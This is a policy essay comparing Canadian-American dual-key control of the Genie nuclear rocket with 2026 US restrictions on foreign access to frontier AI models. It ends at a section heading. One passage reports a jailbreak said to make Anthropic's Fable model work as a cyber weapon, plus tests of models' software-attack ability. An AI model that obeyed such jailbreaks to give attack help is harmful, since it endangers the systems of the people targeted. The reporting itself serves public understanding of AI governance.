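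Until release, the safeguards against misuse were physical. American rules required guards near every loaded alert aircraft and did not allow it to move under its own power. In April 1963 Air Defense Command got permission to taxi aircraft with Genies aboard, provided that barriers made an unauthorised take-off impossible. Some bases could not set up the barriers, and within months the command was willing to give up taxiing if it was allowed to start the engines.

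Once a Voodoo was in the air, its two crew members had everything they needed to fire a Genie, so both governments relied on their discipline. Their instructions were to leave the selector switch sealed until they had confirmation that hostile aircraft were present, and to make it safe again before landing if they still had a rocket. The warhead's delayed arming protected the crew and people below from an accident, but it could not stop a crew that meant to fire.

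### Real keys and coded locks

The Genie almost certainly had no coded lock when it came to Canada. Ray's detailed account of its protective devices lists pins, wire, seals, switches and the delayed arming of the warhead. The Voodoo's racks also had electrical locks to keep a rocket from dropping too soon. None of these needed a code from a higher authority. Ray's history ends in mid-1963 and censors removed parts of it, so it cannot rule out a later modification. Maloney's description of the Canadian storage sites and alert hangars does not mention a coded lock either.

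Some of the confusion may come from the Bomarc, which did involve a key. Each missile lay in its own shelter, usually with the warhead already inside. Maloney reports that the American custodians kept the key to the shelter's access door, that the two-man rule applied inside, and that no Canadian could enter the separate building where Americans serviced the warheads. Americans and Canadians served together on the loading crews. This key unlocked the shelter rather than firing the missile. A Voodoo had to stand where its crew could climb in within minutes, so there is no reason to assume the same procedure applied to the Genie.

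The Thor missiles in Britain came much closer to the popular picture of dual-key control. From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated sixty of these American ballistic missiles, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. For a nuclear launch, a British officer had to turn one key to start the launch sequence and an American officer had to turn a different key to arm the warhead. Either officer could prevent a nuclear strike by refusing to turn a key, up to the last stage of the countdown.

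Thor could use a two-key system because it stood on a fixed launch pad, with both officers at the controls. Canadians occupied both seats of a Voodoo, so an American custodian could stand beside the aircraft but could not fly with it to give or refuse consent when the crew found a bomber.

Allied aircraft in Europe presented the same difficulty, which worried the United States Congress. Late in 1960, members of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They saw allied fighters ready to fly with American nuclear bombs attached, and one young American sentry with a rifle guarding them. The United States formally had custody of those bombs, but a few determined pilots could probably have taken them.

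Agnew took the problem to engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. They developed what became the permissive action link, a coded switch inside the weapon that interrupts the arming circuit. Senior commanders hold the code and release it only after the president authorises use. Someone at the weapon then enters it through a control box, and the switch closes the circuit. Early links had short numerical codes. Later ones used longer codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

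In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such links for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those that American forces would use. The Genies in Canada were under NORAD, which was not a NATO command, so the order did not plainly cover them. The links may also have seemed less urgent in Canada because an air base there was much less likely than one in Germany to fall to an invading army.

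With a permissive action link, a crew that took off without permission could not have used its weapon, so the American guard would have mattered much less. But the link would not have given Canada a second key. The code comes from the owner's side, so a link by itself strengthens only the owner's veto. For two-key control, the host would need its own code or control of some other part of the system that the owner could not do without.

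### What each side could withhold

Canada supplied the aircraft and the crew. Because the United States could keep a Genie in storage and Canada could keep a Voodoo on the ground, neither could send up a Canadian interceptor with a nuclear rocket unless the other cooperated. "Dual-key" is a fair description if two-key control means any arrangement in which use requires two parties to agree.

The American veto was stronger than the Canadian one. Canada had no nuclear air defence without American rockets, while the United States had about seventeen Voodoo squadrons of its own and a much larger stock of Genies to arm them. Canada could refuse to take part, but refusing would not stop the Americans from using the weapon elsewhere. Canada also had no physical means of controlling American aircraft over its own territory, so any control it had over them depended on agreements.

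The vetoes also ended early. The American officer beside a Thor could change his mind until the warhead was armed, but a custodian at Comox gave up the rocket when the Voodoo left, perhaps long before its crew saw a target, and could not disarm or recall it after that. Any later decision to hold fire would work only if it reached the crew by radio and they obeyed it.

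## Who could authorise a Genie to be fired, and how real was Canada's say?

Firing a Genie was supposed to require both governments' agreement, as The Press reported in August 1963. By September 1965, Pearson had given his permission in advance for a surprise attack. The Americans would therefore not have had to ask him while bombers were on the way, although readers of the report could reasonably have assumed that they would and that he could refuse.

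### Informed, consulted or asked for consent

A country that hosts another's weapons may have a right to be informed, to be consulted or to consent. A host with only a right to be informed has no part in the decision. Consultation lets the host argue its case before the decision, though the owner can still go ahead. If the owner needs the host's consent, the host can stop the weapon's use.

At first, the United States promised only to keep Canada informed about the use of nuclear weapons. In the summer of 1950 the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, began placing nuclear weapons at Goose Bay with no agreement to consult Canada about using them. That December the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington, worried by President Truman's remarks about using the atomic bomb in Korea. According to the National Security Archive's *Consultation is Presidential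 Business* (2005), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, Truman told Attlee he would consult London before using the bomb unless the United States was under attack, but refused to put this in writing. The public statement promised only to keep Britain "informed", and the State Department told Canadian diplomats that the same understanding covered Canada.

In January 1951 A. D. P. Heeney, the senior official in Canada's foreign ministry, told the prime minister that American atomic energy law barred the United States from promising to consult any government. Heeney thought Canada needed something firmer, because the Americans also wanted to launch nuclear strikes from Canadian bases.

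Canada got a stronger form of words in 1952. Winston Churchill had obtained a statement that using British bases in an emergency would be a matter for "joint decision", and the Truman administration extended it to Canada. This did not guarantee a right of consent, though it sounds like one. No American president accepted a general veto, and the decision was to be joint "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time", which in a sudden attack might leave no time to ask.

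These assurances also depended on who was in office. In 1953 President Eisenhower declined to renew Truman's private promise to Attlee and reaffirmed only the public statement about bases. The British learned to ask for new confirmation whenever either country changed its leader.

The United States did sometimes promise to seek consent, within narrow limits. In 1960 Britain was about to host American submarines armed with Polaris nuclear missiles, and Prime Minister Macmillan suggested that the two countries decide jointly on any launch within 100 miles of British territory. Eisenhower agreed that no submarine would launch inside British territorial waters without Britain's consent. Everywhere else, he promised only to "take every possible step to consult". The veto barely constrained him, since a submarine could sail a few miles further out before launching.

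### Who could raise the alert

In air defence, Canada's say depended heavily on the alert level. Under the terms of 1957 and 1959, American aircraft carrying Genies could enter Canadian airspace once a warning or alert was declared. According to NORAD's history, American crews over Canada had to follow either the Canadian government's rules for its own aircraft or rules that NORAD's commander drew up and both governments approved.

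The National Security Archive describes the agreement of the late 1950s as requiring high-level Canadian approval before the US Air Force could fire Genies over Canada. NORAD's summary of the 1959 terms doesn't mention Canadian approval at the moment of firing. The two accounts are consistent if Canada gave its approval by accepting the rules in advance, in which case no one had to ask Ottawa before firing at a particular bomber.

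An alert could therefore have serious consequences for Canada, but the Canadian government did not always know when there was one. The historian John Clearwater reports that in 1958 Diefenbaker learned from the press that NORAD had gone on alert, although NORAD's deputy commander was a Canadian.

An agreement that took effect on 2 October 1959 dealt with this problem, at least for crises that built up slowly. When international tension raised "factors of overriding political significance", the two countries' military chiefs were to consult their political leaders and agree before increasing NORAD's readiness. The political leaders would hold parallel talks. The two sides would also agree on whether to announce the change and in what words. Whenever possible, each country's chiefs were to hear of important exercises in advance so that their government could answer public questions.

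The US Joint Chiefs of Staff introduced the DEFCON scale for American commands on 1 November. NORAD told the head of the RCAF about the scale in December, but it did ask the Canadian chiefs to approve a new regulation the following month. NORAD's version of the scale added a state above DEFCON 1, "Air Defense Emergency".

NORAD's commander could still act alone if an attack appeared on the radar. According to a Canadian record from June 1963, quoted by Maloney, he could declare DEFCON 1 on tactical evidence and then declare an approaching aircraft hostile. After both declarations, he could destroy it with nuclear weapons as soon as it entered American airspace, which began three miles offshore. He could therefore himself create one of the conditions for using the weapons.

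### The commander's other post

NORAD's first commander, General Earle Partridge, also led the purely American Continental Air Defense Command (CONAD). That post gave him an authority that did not come from the joint command.

The idea came from a panel of scientists and engineers that studied the danger of a surprise attack and reported to Eisenhower. In February 1955 the panel, led by James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended giving the military "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads" in air defence. It argued that after bombers were detected, there might not be enough time to get the president's permission before having to shoot at them. On 18 April 1956 Eisenhower signed an authorisation that let commanders use nuclear air defence weapons in certain emergencies without asking again.

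Eisenhower meant the advance authorisation to be secret, but Partridge described it in a magazine interview in September 1957. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) reproduces the exchange. Partridge said that the president had authorised him to use any weapon he had "if there is a hostile aircraft in the system". He said he didn't need to wire Washington first, though his staff "probably would be on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

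The interview attracted little attention until October 1958, when *The New York Times* reported that NORAD could fire a nuclear weapon without Eisenhower's specific approval. The deputy secretary of defence, Donald Quarles, demanded an explanation, and the Pentagon tightened its ban on discussing the subject.

That same autumn, according to Clearwater, an American official told Ottawa that NORAD's commander had no advance authority to use nuclear weapons. This was correct in a narrow sense, because Partridge held that authority as commander of CONAD. But he commanded both organisations, and he kept his American powers while acting for NORAD. Anyone in Ottawa who relied on the answer would have misjudged what he could do in an attack. It is unclear whether the official meant to mislead the Canadians.

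Some senior Americans feared what allies would do if they knew. By 1958 Eisenhower's staff were drafting wider instructions, which would let top commanders respond with nuclear weapons to other kinds of attack if they could not reach the president. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that the instructions were bound to leak, and that allies might then try to restrict the weapons or expel American forces (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). To keep the instructions secret, Eisenhower planned to let only six or seven commanders read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

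Eisenhower also tried to keep the authority narrow. He reworked the drafts to rule out use "through accident or misinformation", and the final instructions covered major attacks rather than border incidents. A commander's authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor. These limits protected the president's control but gave allied governments no part in the decision.

### Four minutes

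In June 1963 NORAD staged a twenty-minute mock battle for President Kennedy at its headquarters. The imaginary Soviet force had 90 intercontinental missiles, 20 to 30 missile submarines and 200 bombers. Maloney quotes a detailed account of the battle.

The attack began when the enemy cut a cable that carried warnings from the missile-detection radars. Soviet forces shot down an American radar aircraft over the Pacific, and then the radars showed incoming missiles. Before those missiles landed, nuclear weapons exploded on both coasts, presumably fired by submarines. NORAD's commander called the war rooms in Washington and Ottawa. He said he had gone to DEFCON 1 and was launching his fighters, and asked for "reaffirmation on the use of nuclear weapons". Both war rooms confirmed their leaders' decisions to carry on. The deputy commander then authorised the regional commands to use their weapons,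 about four minutes after the first radar warning.

Four minutes is fast for a decision by two governments, but conditions were close to ideal. Kennedy was in the building, and the Canadian prime minister's answer was part of the demonstration, so nobody had to find or wake the real one. Canada had also not yet signed the agreement to accept warheads. The word "reaffirmation" suggests that the staff did not expect the leaders to decide from scratch. In the demonstration, the leaders confirmed a course the commander had already begun.

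The Genie was a weapon against bombers, but permission to use it was urgent because missiles would land long before the bombers arrived. In the exercise, the bombers were still hours away when they crossed the northern radar line, so an attack by bombers alone would have left time for a telephone call, perhaps several. By the end of the mock battle, about half the regional commands were working from alternate command posts. If permission to use nuclear weapons had not reached them before the missiles did, it might never have arrived.

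Requiring two leaders makes the problem worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the commander had a 90 per cent chance of reaching each leader in time, independently of the other. The chance of reaching both would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so in about one attack in five the commander would still be waiting for at least one of them.

The governments therefore had to decide in advance what the commander should do if no answer came. If he had to hold fire, an enemy could weaken the air defences by cutting telephone lines, and the mock attack had opened with a cut cable. If he could fire, he had advance authorisation, even if the governments still called the decision joint. Requiring both leaders to agree works well when there is time to ask them, but under a missile attack the decision tends to depend on what they agreed beforehand.

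British and American officials had found a way to postpone the decision for bombers. Under a 1958 procedure, commanders who received short warning of an attack could send bombers as far as a specified line, which the crews could not cross without definite instructions. Interceptors could also take off before anyone had authorised them to fire, but their crews would then need an order by radio during the battle, by which time missiles might have destroyed the command posts that would send it.

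Advance authorisation could also limit the owner's choices. In research presented by the National Security Archive, the historian Christopher Bright found that during the Cuban missile crisis, top American defence officials wanted to meet any bomber attack with conventional weapons only. They had not realised how completely the air defence plans and deployments relied on nuclear weapons.

Even after watching the exercise, the Canadians recorded "some uncertainty as to exactly at what point the President authorizes" general use of the defensive weapons. The writer of the record assumed that DEFCON 1 would coincide with presidential approval for wider retaliation. He or she also found it inconceivable that air defence forces would act on their own, although Eisenhower had made that possible seven years earlier.

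### What Johnson and Pearson approved

The 1963 agreement established the principle of joint consent but left the procedure for later. The Bomarc warheads and the Genies were in service before the two governments had worked out how to authorise their use. The National Security Archive attributes the delay partly to the 1964 American election and the Vietnam War.

The matter became urgent in July 1965, when Canadian foreign ministry officials learned that the US Air Force had moved nuclear weapons for its interceptors into Goose Bay. Washington had earlier claimed to have no immediate plans to do so. The two governments had not agreed on any specific authorisation for using these weapons. The Canadians hoped an official at the American embassy would tell them what President Johnson's own authorisation contained, so that both countries could work from the same terms.

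On 17 September 1965 Johnson and Pearson approved a consultation agreement and an authorisation to NORAD's commander. The agreement is in the Canadian archives as the Government of Canada's *Agreement on Authorization and Consultation*. The prime minister's part of the authorisation is in Canada Declassified's *Prime Minister's Letter of Timely Authorization to Commander-In-Chief NORAD*. "Timely" was a euphemism, since the commander might use the permission before anyone in Ottawa knew what had happened.

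The authorisation covered both American and Canadian nuclear-armed forces under NORAD. The National Security Archive explains that the commander could use their nuclear weapons after a declaration of DEFCON 1 or Air Defense Emergency. The president and the prime minister were to decide on that declaration through "prior consultation", and declaring either amounted to a decision to begin military action. But in "emergency circumstances" the commander could use the weapons without waiting for the two leaders.

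The table puts the 1965 terms beside the earlier understandings.

| Situation | Who decided | When Canada gave its approval |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD raises its readiness during political tension, from October 1959 | Both countries' military chiefs, after consulting political leaders | During the crisis |
| American Genies enter Canadian airspace, from June 1959 | NORAD's commander, by declaring Air Defense Readiness | In advance |
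| NORAD uses nuclear weapons after DEFCON 1 or Air Defense Emergency, from September 1965 | The president and prime minister, by agreeing to the declaration | During the crisis |
| NORAD uses nuclear weapons in "emergency circumstances", from September 1965 | NORAD's commander | In advance |

Pearson knew he was following an American precedent. A memorandum of 20 August told him that officials had known for some time that the president had "made an arrangement for prior authorization, to apply in emergencies". The State Department then shared the wording of Johnson's authorisation, and Pearson approved essentially the same text. Dulles had expected allies who discovered the American delegation of authority to restrict it or expel American forces, but Canada adopted its own version after discovering it.

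### Did Canada have a veto?

Canada's veto was strongest over its own Voodoos and Bomarcs, and after 1965 the deliberate procedure for authorising nuclear use also required the prime minister's agreement. But a refusal would mainly have held back Canadian forces. During the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD's commander used his American post to put American air defence forces on DEFCON 3, and then, as head of the joint command, asked Canada to match it. That level was equivalent to Canada's "Ready State", according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Diefenbaker delayed for two days, but this did not stop the American alert.

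Canada's only control over American interceptors in its airspace came from the agreed rules. It had no veto over American air defence of the United States itself, even though fighting near the border could have affected Canadian cities.

Canada's influence was greatest in peacetime, when it could refuse to store the weapons, as Diefenbaker did, or end the arrangement and return them to the United States. In a slowly growing crisis, it had a right to be consulted about readiness and, from 1965, a part in the decision to declare DEFCON 1. For a sudden attack, Canada had already agreed to their use. A later prime minister could presumably have withdrawn Pearson's letter, but only before an attack began.

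Pearson's bargain was more sensible than it may sound. Canadians who feared entrapment worried mostly that Washington would escalate a crisis, and in that case the 1965 agreement gave the prime minister a say. If nuclear weapons were already exploding on both coasts, refusing to use the Genie would have protected very little. West Germany, which had far more American nuclear weapons on its soil, got less in 1968. The United States promised to consult it about limited use of the weapons based there, but gave it no say in a general release.

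The phrase "emergency circumstances" was the weak point, because the commander would have to judge whether they existed, probably with damaged communications and only minutes to think. If he mistook a false alarm for an attack, a second government's opinion could have been very valuable, but the advance authorisation allowed him to proceed without it.

Canada also had limited ways to check that the Americans respected its role. Diefenbaker had read about an alert in the press, and in 1965 officials learned of the weapons at Goose Bay only after they arrived. The Canadian deputy at NORAD's headquarters was probably the best source of information, since he could follow the joint command's alerts and take part in its decisions. But the commander could receive separate orders as an American officer, and Eisenhower's rules for the wider instructions would have kept a Canadian deputy from reading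 them. Nobody on the ground in Canada could tell whether an American crew flying overhead had permission to fire.

The wording of Johnson's authorisation was much more useful to Ottawa than the answer it had received in 1958, because Pearson could compare what the president had allowed with what he himself was about to allow. He still had to trust that Johnson had issued no other instructions and that Washington would tell him if it changed the authorisation.

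## Who decides today whether another country may use a frontier model?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of the most capable AI models in the world. Allied governments had no role like Pearson's in 1965, when he could read the terms the American president had approved before giving NORAD's commander advance authorisation. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

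Both models belonged to Anthropic, a San Francisco developer. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, largely to help them secure their own systems. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks.

### Eighteen days in June

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic on 12 June. From then on, the company needed a government licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

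Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about what had prompted the letter, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. The dispute began with a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

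In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. By its account, a user asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic also complained that the government had presented its evidence only verbally, which made the dispute hard for outsiders to judge.

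Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the Mythos licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A Canadian engineer at one of them could therefore use Mythos again, but the Canadian government still could not. Fable stayed under the original order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

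A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had added more classifiers, programs that detect and block attempts to get round the safeguards, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Fable returned on 1 July, but Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again.

### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

American export controls cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to make or use a controlled item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS usually publishes a rule that applies to every company, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced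 chips to China.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. He used these powers to cover foreigners from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for using such grounds to impose a worldwide licence requirement.

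Lawyers found it even stranger that Commerce treated the use of a model as an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, a computer that Anthropic controls sends back an answer, but not the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

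The government's best reply is that a rival with access to a model could reproduce some of its abilities without getting its weights. The rival could do this by distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The export rules treat showing source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". But they exempt object code, the compiled version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model a controlled release.

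Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal authority plausible. He separates three things it might control. The law fits weights best, because they are the technology itself, but controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Some of the model's answers might also count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. A ban on all foreign use is hardest to defend, because the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about that.

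Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed much of the immediate reason for a court to rule.

### The earlier rule on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule. It was the first rule to put export controls on the weights of closed models, which are models whose developers keep the weights private. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and largely exempted companies based in eighteen close US partners, including Canada. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights to most other countries, but not to let users there query the models.

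The government never enforced the weights rule. BIS announced its rescission in May 2025 and completed it only in November 2026, as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule mostly about chips. That was slower than in Rozenshtein's account, which says President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office. The weights rule was therefore apparently still on the books when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Unlike his letter, it had at least set a public threshold and treated allies differently from adversaries.

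### Screening OpenAI's users

OpenAI was about to launch a new model, GPT-5.6, while Fable was offline. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

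OpenAI agreed, and said on 26 June that it had started with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", according to Fortune (2026). That could mean only that OpenAI had sent the government a list. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) go further in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, reporting that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the model's users. OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

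The restriction lasted less than two weeks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.6, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a wide release. The government shared in authorising the release, but OpenAI still carried it out by opening access to each user.

Later that month, ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, cited two people who said the government was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves private companies' releases. Companies may officially be free to ignore such requests, but OpenAI received one less than two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose two models in one evening.

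### A review procedure that nobody can read

Trump had ordered a standing review procedure on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that developers may volunteer a model for government testing for up to 30 days before its release. National security agencies use classified tests to decide which models qualify, and the government can also choose "trusted partners" to receive early access. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

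Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of it, based on sources briefed on White House meetings about it. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the developer must limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. These custody rules serve some of the same purposes as the fences and two-man rule around a Genie, but here the developer guards its own property under the government's conditions.

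Axios found it unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework's text was also still secret, so an ally cannot look up the conditions under which it might get a new American model.

### How allied governments reacted

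Reporters asked Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, about the ban while he was in Ireland on his way to a G7 meeting. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, according to Fortune (2026), but countries would be doing something wrong if they failed to diversify. He added, "It is never a good idea to have one option." Carney was responding to a decision the Americans had already made, whereas Diefenbaker's government had faced a choice about whether to accept American warheads.

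The European Union had begun a drive for "tech sovereignty" earlier that month. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, asked that any solution not discriminate against partners. The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models, according to the Grenada Chronicle, but disclosed few details. The order made no exception for Britain, which had perhaps the best claim to one because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

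The episode was short, and allies could still use Anthropic's other models during it. The longer-term worry is that if the best models find software flaws faster than people can, a country without them may have to defend its power grid with worse tools than its attackers have. Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, describe access as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days. They consider the threat to cyber defence a future one, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

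Most of these countries cannot build a national alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

### American models on foreign soil

American developers usually run their models on servers they own or rent, and sell access. Some countries want the servers within their borders, partly to keep their data under their own law and partly because a model in a local data centre seems harder to take away.

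The United Arab Emirates has the best-known project of this kind. In May 2025, Trump and the country's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. A week later OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt section of the campus. It was the first project in "OpenAI for Countries", a programme for building AI infrastructure with foreign governments. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate it.

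This division of labour resembles the one at a Canadian air base with an American custodial detachment. The Emiratis supply the site and the building, while American companies run the machines inside. Much less is public about the weights, such as whether OpenAI will keep its best ones there and who will guard them. As operators, OpenAI and Oracle could presumably shut down the service. The US government controls exports of the chips and could send OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. The Emirati authorities could close the site or cut off its electricity, but they would then lose the service.

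Moving a model abroad may strengthen Washington's legal claim over it, even though the host country would be physically closer to the model. Lawyers doubt that letting a model answer a foreigner's question is an export, but putting its weights on a disk in Abu Dhabi means sending the technology itself out of the country.

The Emirati government does not seem to think the campus has settled the matter. After the June ban, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" rather than "having something that gets imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

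Canada's nearest equivalent appears to be a commercial arrangement. Amazon and Microsoft have served some Anthropic and OpenAI models from data centres in Quebec since at least 2024. Customers contract with these American companies, and the Canadian government has no part in guarding the weights or deciding when to switch the models off. A server in Montreal would not have kept Fable running on 12 June, because Anthropic withdrew it from every user. The Canadian government also signed a memorandum with Cohere in August 2025, but Cohere is based in Toronto, so Canada is the home state in that case.

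More arrangements like the Emirati one may follow, because the US government is promoting them. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* describes a programme that encourages American companies to form consortia and export complete AI systems, from hardware to applications. The consortia can ask for government help, such as faster export licences.

### Where the keys are

The table compares the Genie with two ways an ally can use an American model. The last column is based on the announced plan for Stargate UAE.

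| Part of control | Genie in Canada | Model used remotely | Model in a data centre in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | United States | Developer | Developer |
| Custody | US Air Force detachment | Developer and its cloud supplier | American operators in an Emirati-built site |
| Release | United States | Developer | Developer |
| Authorisation | Both governments | Developer, unless the US government forbids it | Developer, unless either government forbids it |
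| Ability to operate | Canada, with American help | Developer | American operators |

The United States needed Canada's cooperation to launch a Canadian Voodoo fighter, but an ally that uses a model remotely supplies nothing the developer needs except money. The ally can ban the model on its own territory, but it cannot compel access to it and has no say in what the developer or the United States does with it elsewhere. A country that hosts the developer's data centres has more bargaining power because the developer wants its land and electricity, though the developer also has data centres in other countries.

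The developer can also refuse an ally access to a model, a veto that has no counterpart in the Genie arrangement. After Commerce lifted the June controls, the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, which required Anthropic to admit it to Project Glasswing, the programme through which the company shared the model with selected organisations. In the meantime, the Commission had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. An ally therefore needs approval from both the US government and the developer. The two can disagree, as Lutnick and Anthropic did in June, and an ally might then benefit from having the developer argue for its customers, although Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours while saying it was wrong.

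This means that a frontier model can have two keys without the ally holding either of them.

### Should the home state decide alone?

Speed is the strongest argument for leaving the decision to the home state. If someone finds a way to turn a public model into a hacking tool, thousands of people could be using it that way the next day. A single government can act in an evening, whereas a committee of allies would need to see the evidence, which might explain how to do the damage. The home state is also the only government with direct legal power over the developer. And each additional ally that receives a powerful model gives adversaries another possible route to it.

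Even critics of the June order accept part of this argument. Anthropic said in its protest that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a process set by law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recommends that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. These critics object to a power without public standards, used by an administration already in a bitter dispute with the company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out.

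That suspicion does not show that the jailbreak was harmless. Amazon's investment in Anthropic also makes it an unlikely accuser if the affair was purely political. But allies had to accept the American decision without knowing whether its main cause was a security flaw or a feud.

The order was also poorly targeted. It cut off defenders along with possible attackers, and as written it barred some of the Anthropic researchers who might have been needed to fix the flaw. It also gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers when the administration wanted the world to build on American AI. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the embargo damaged that goal.

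The need for speed justifies letting one government shut off a model first and explain afterwards. It is a weaker reason for letting that government alone decide when to restore access, which took eighteen days in June. Britain already had an institute that knew Fable's safeguards and could have given a second opinion in that time. An advance authorisation for the Genie had to cover the whole decision because a nuclear explosion can't be undone. Access to a model can be restored, so an ally could still have a useful say after the shutdown.

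Sole control also works only while the home state's developers are well ahead. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 and planned to let anyone download its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested how well the model could attack software. Against 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs code in web browsers, it never gained the most serious kind of control, whereas the best closed models did so about twenty times on average. On a simulated company network, it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller gap. An ally that lost access to an American model would therefore still give up a great deal by switching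 to Kimi K3, but Washington could not take the weights away once the ally had downloaded them.

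## Where does two-key control fail for software that can be copied?

An ally can keep Kimi K3's downloaded weights in a way that Canada could never have kept a Genie. Two-key control of the rocket depended on each Genie being a single object that its guards would notice was missing, that its owner could take back, and that was used up when fired. Neither government had to negotiate these conditions because they hold for almost any large weapon, but they don't hold for weights.

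### Four facts about a rocket

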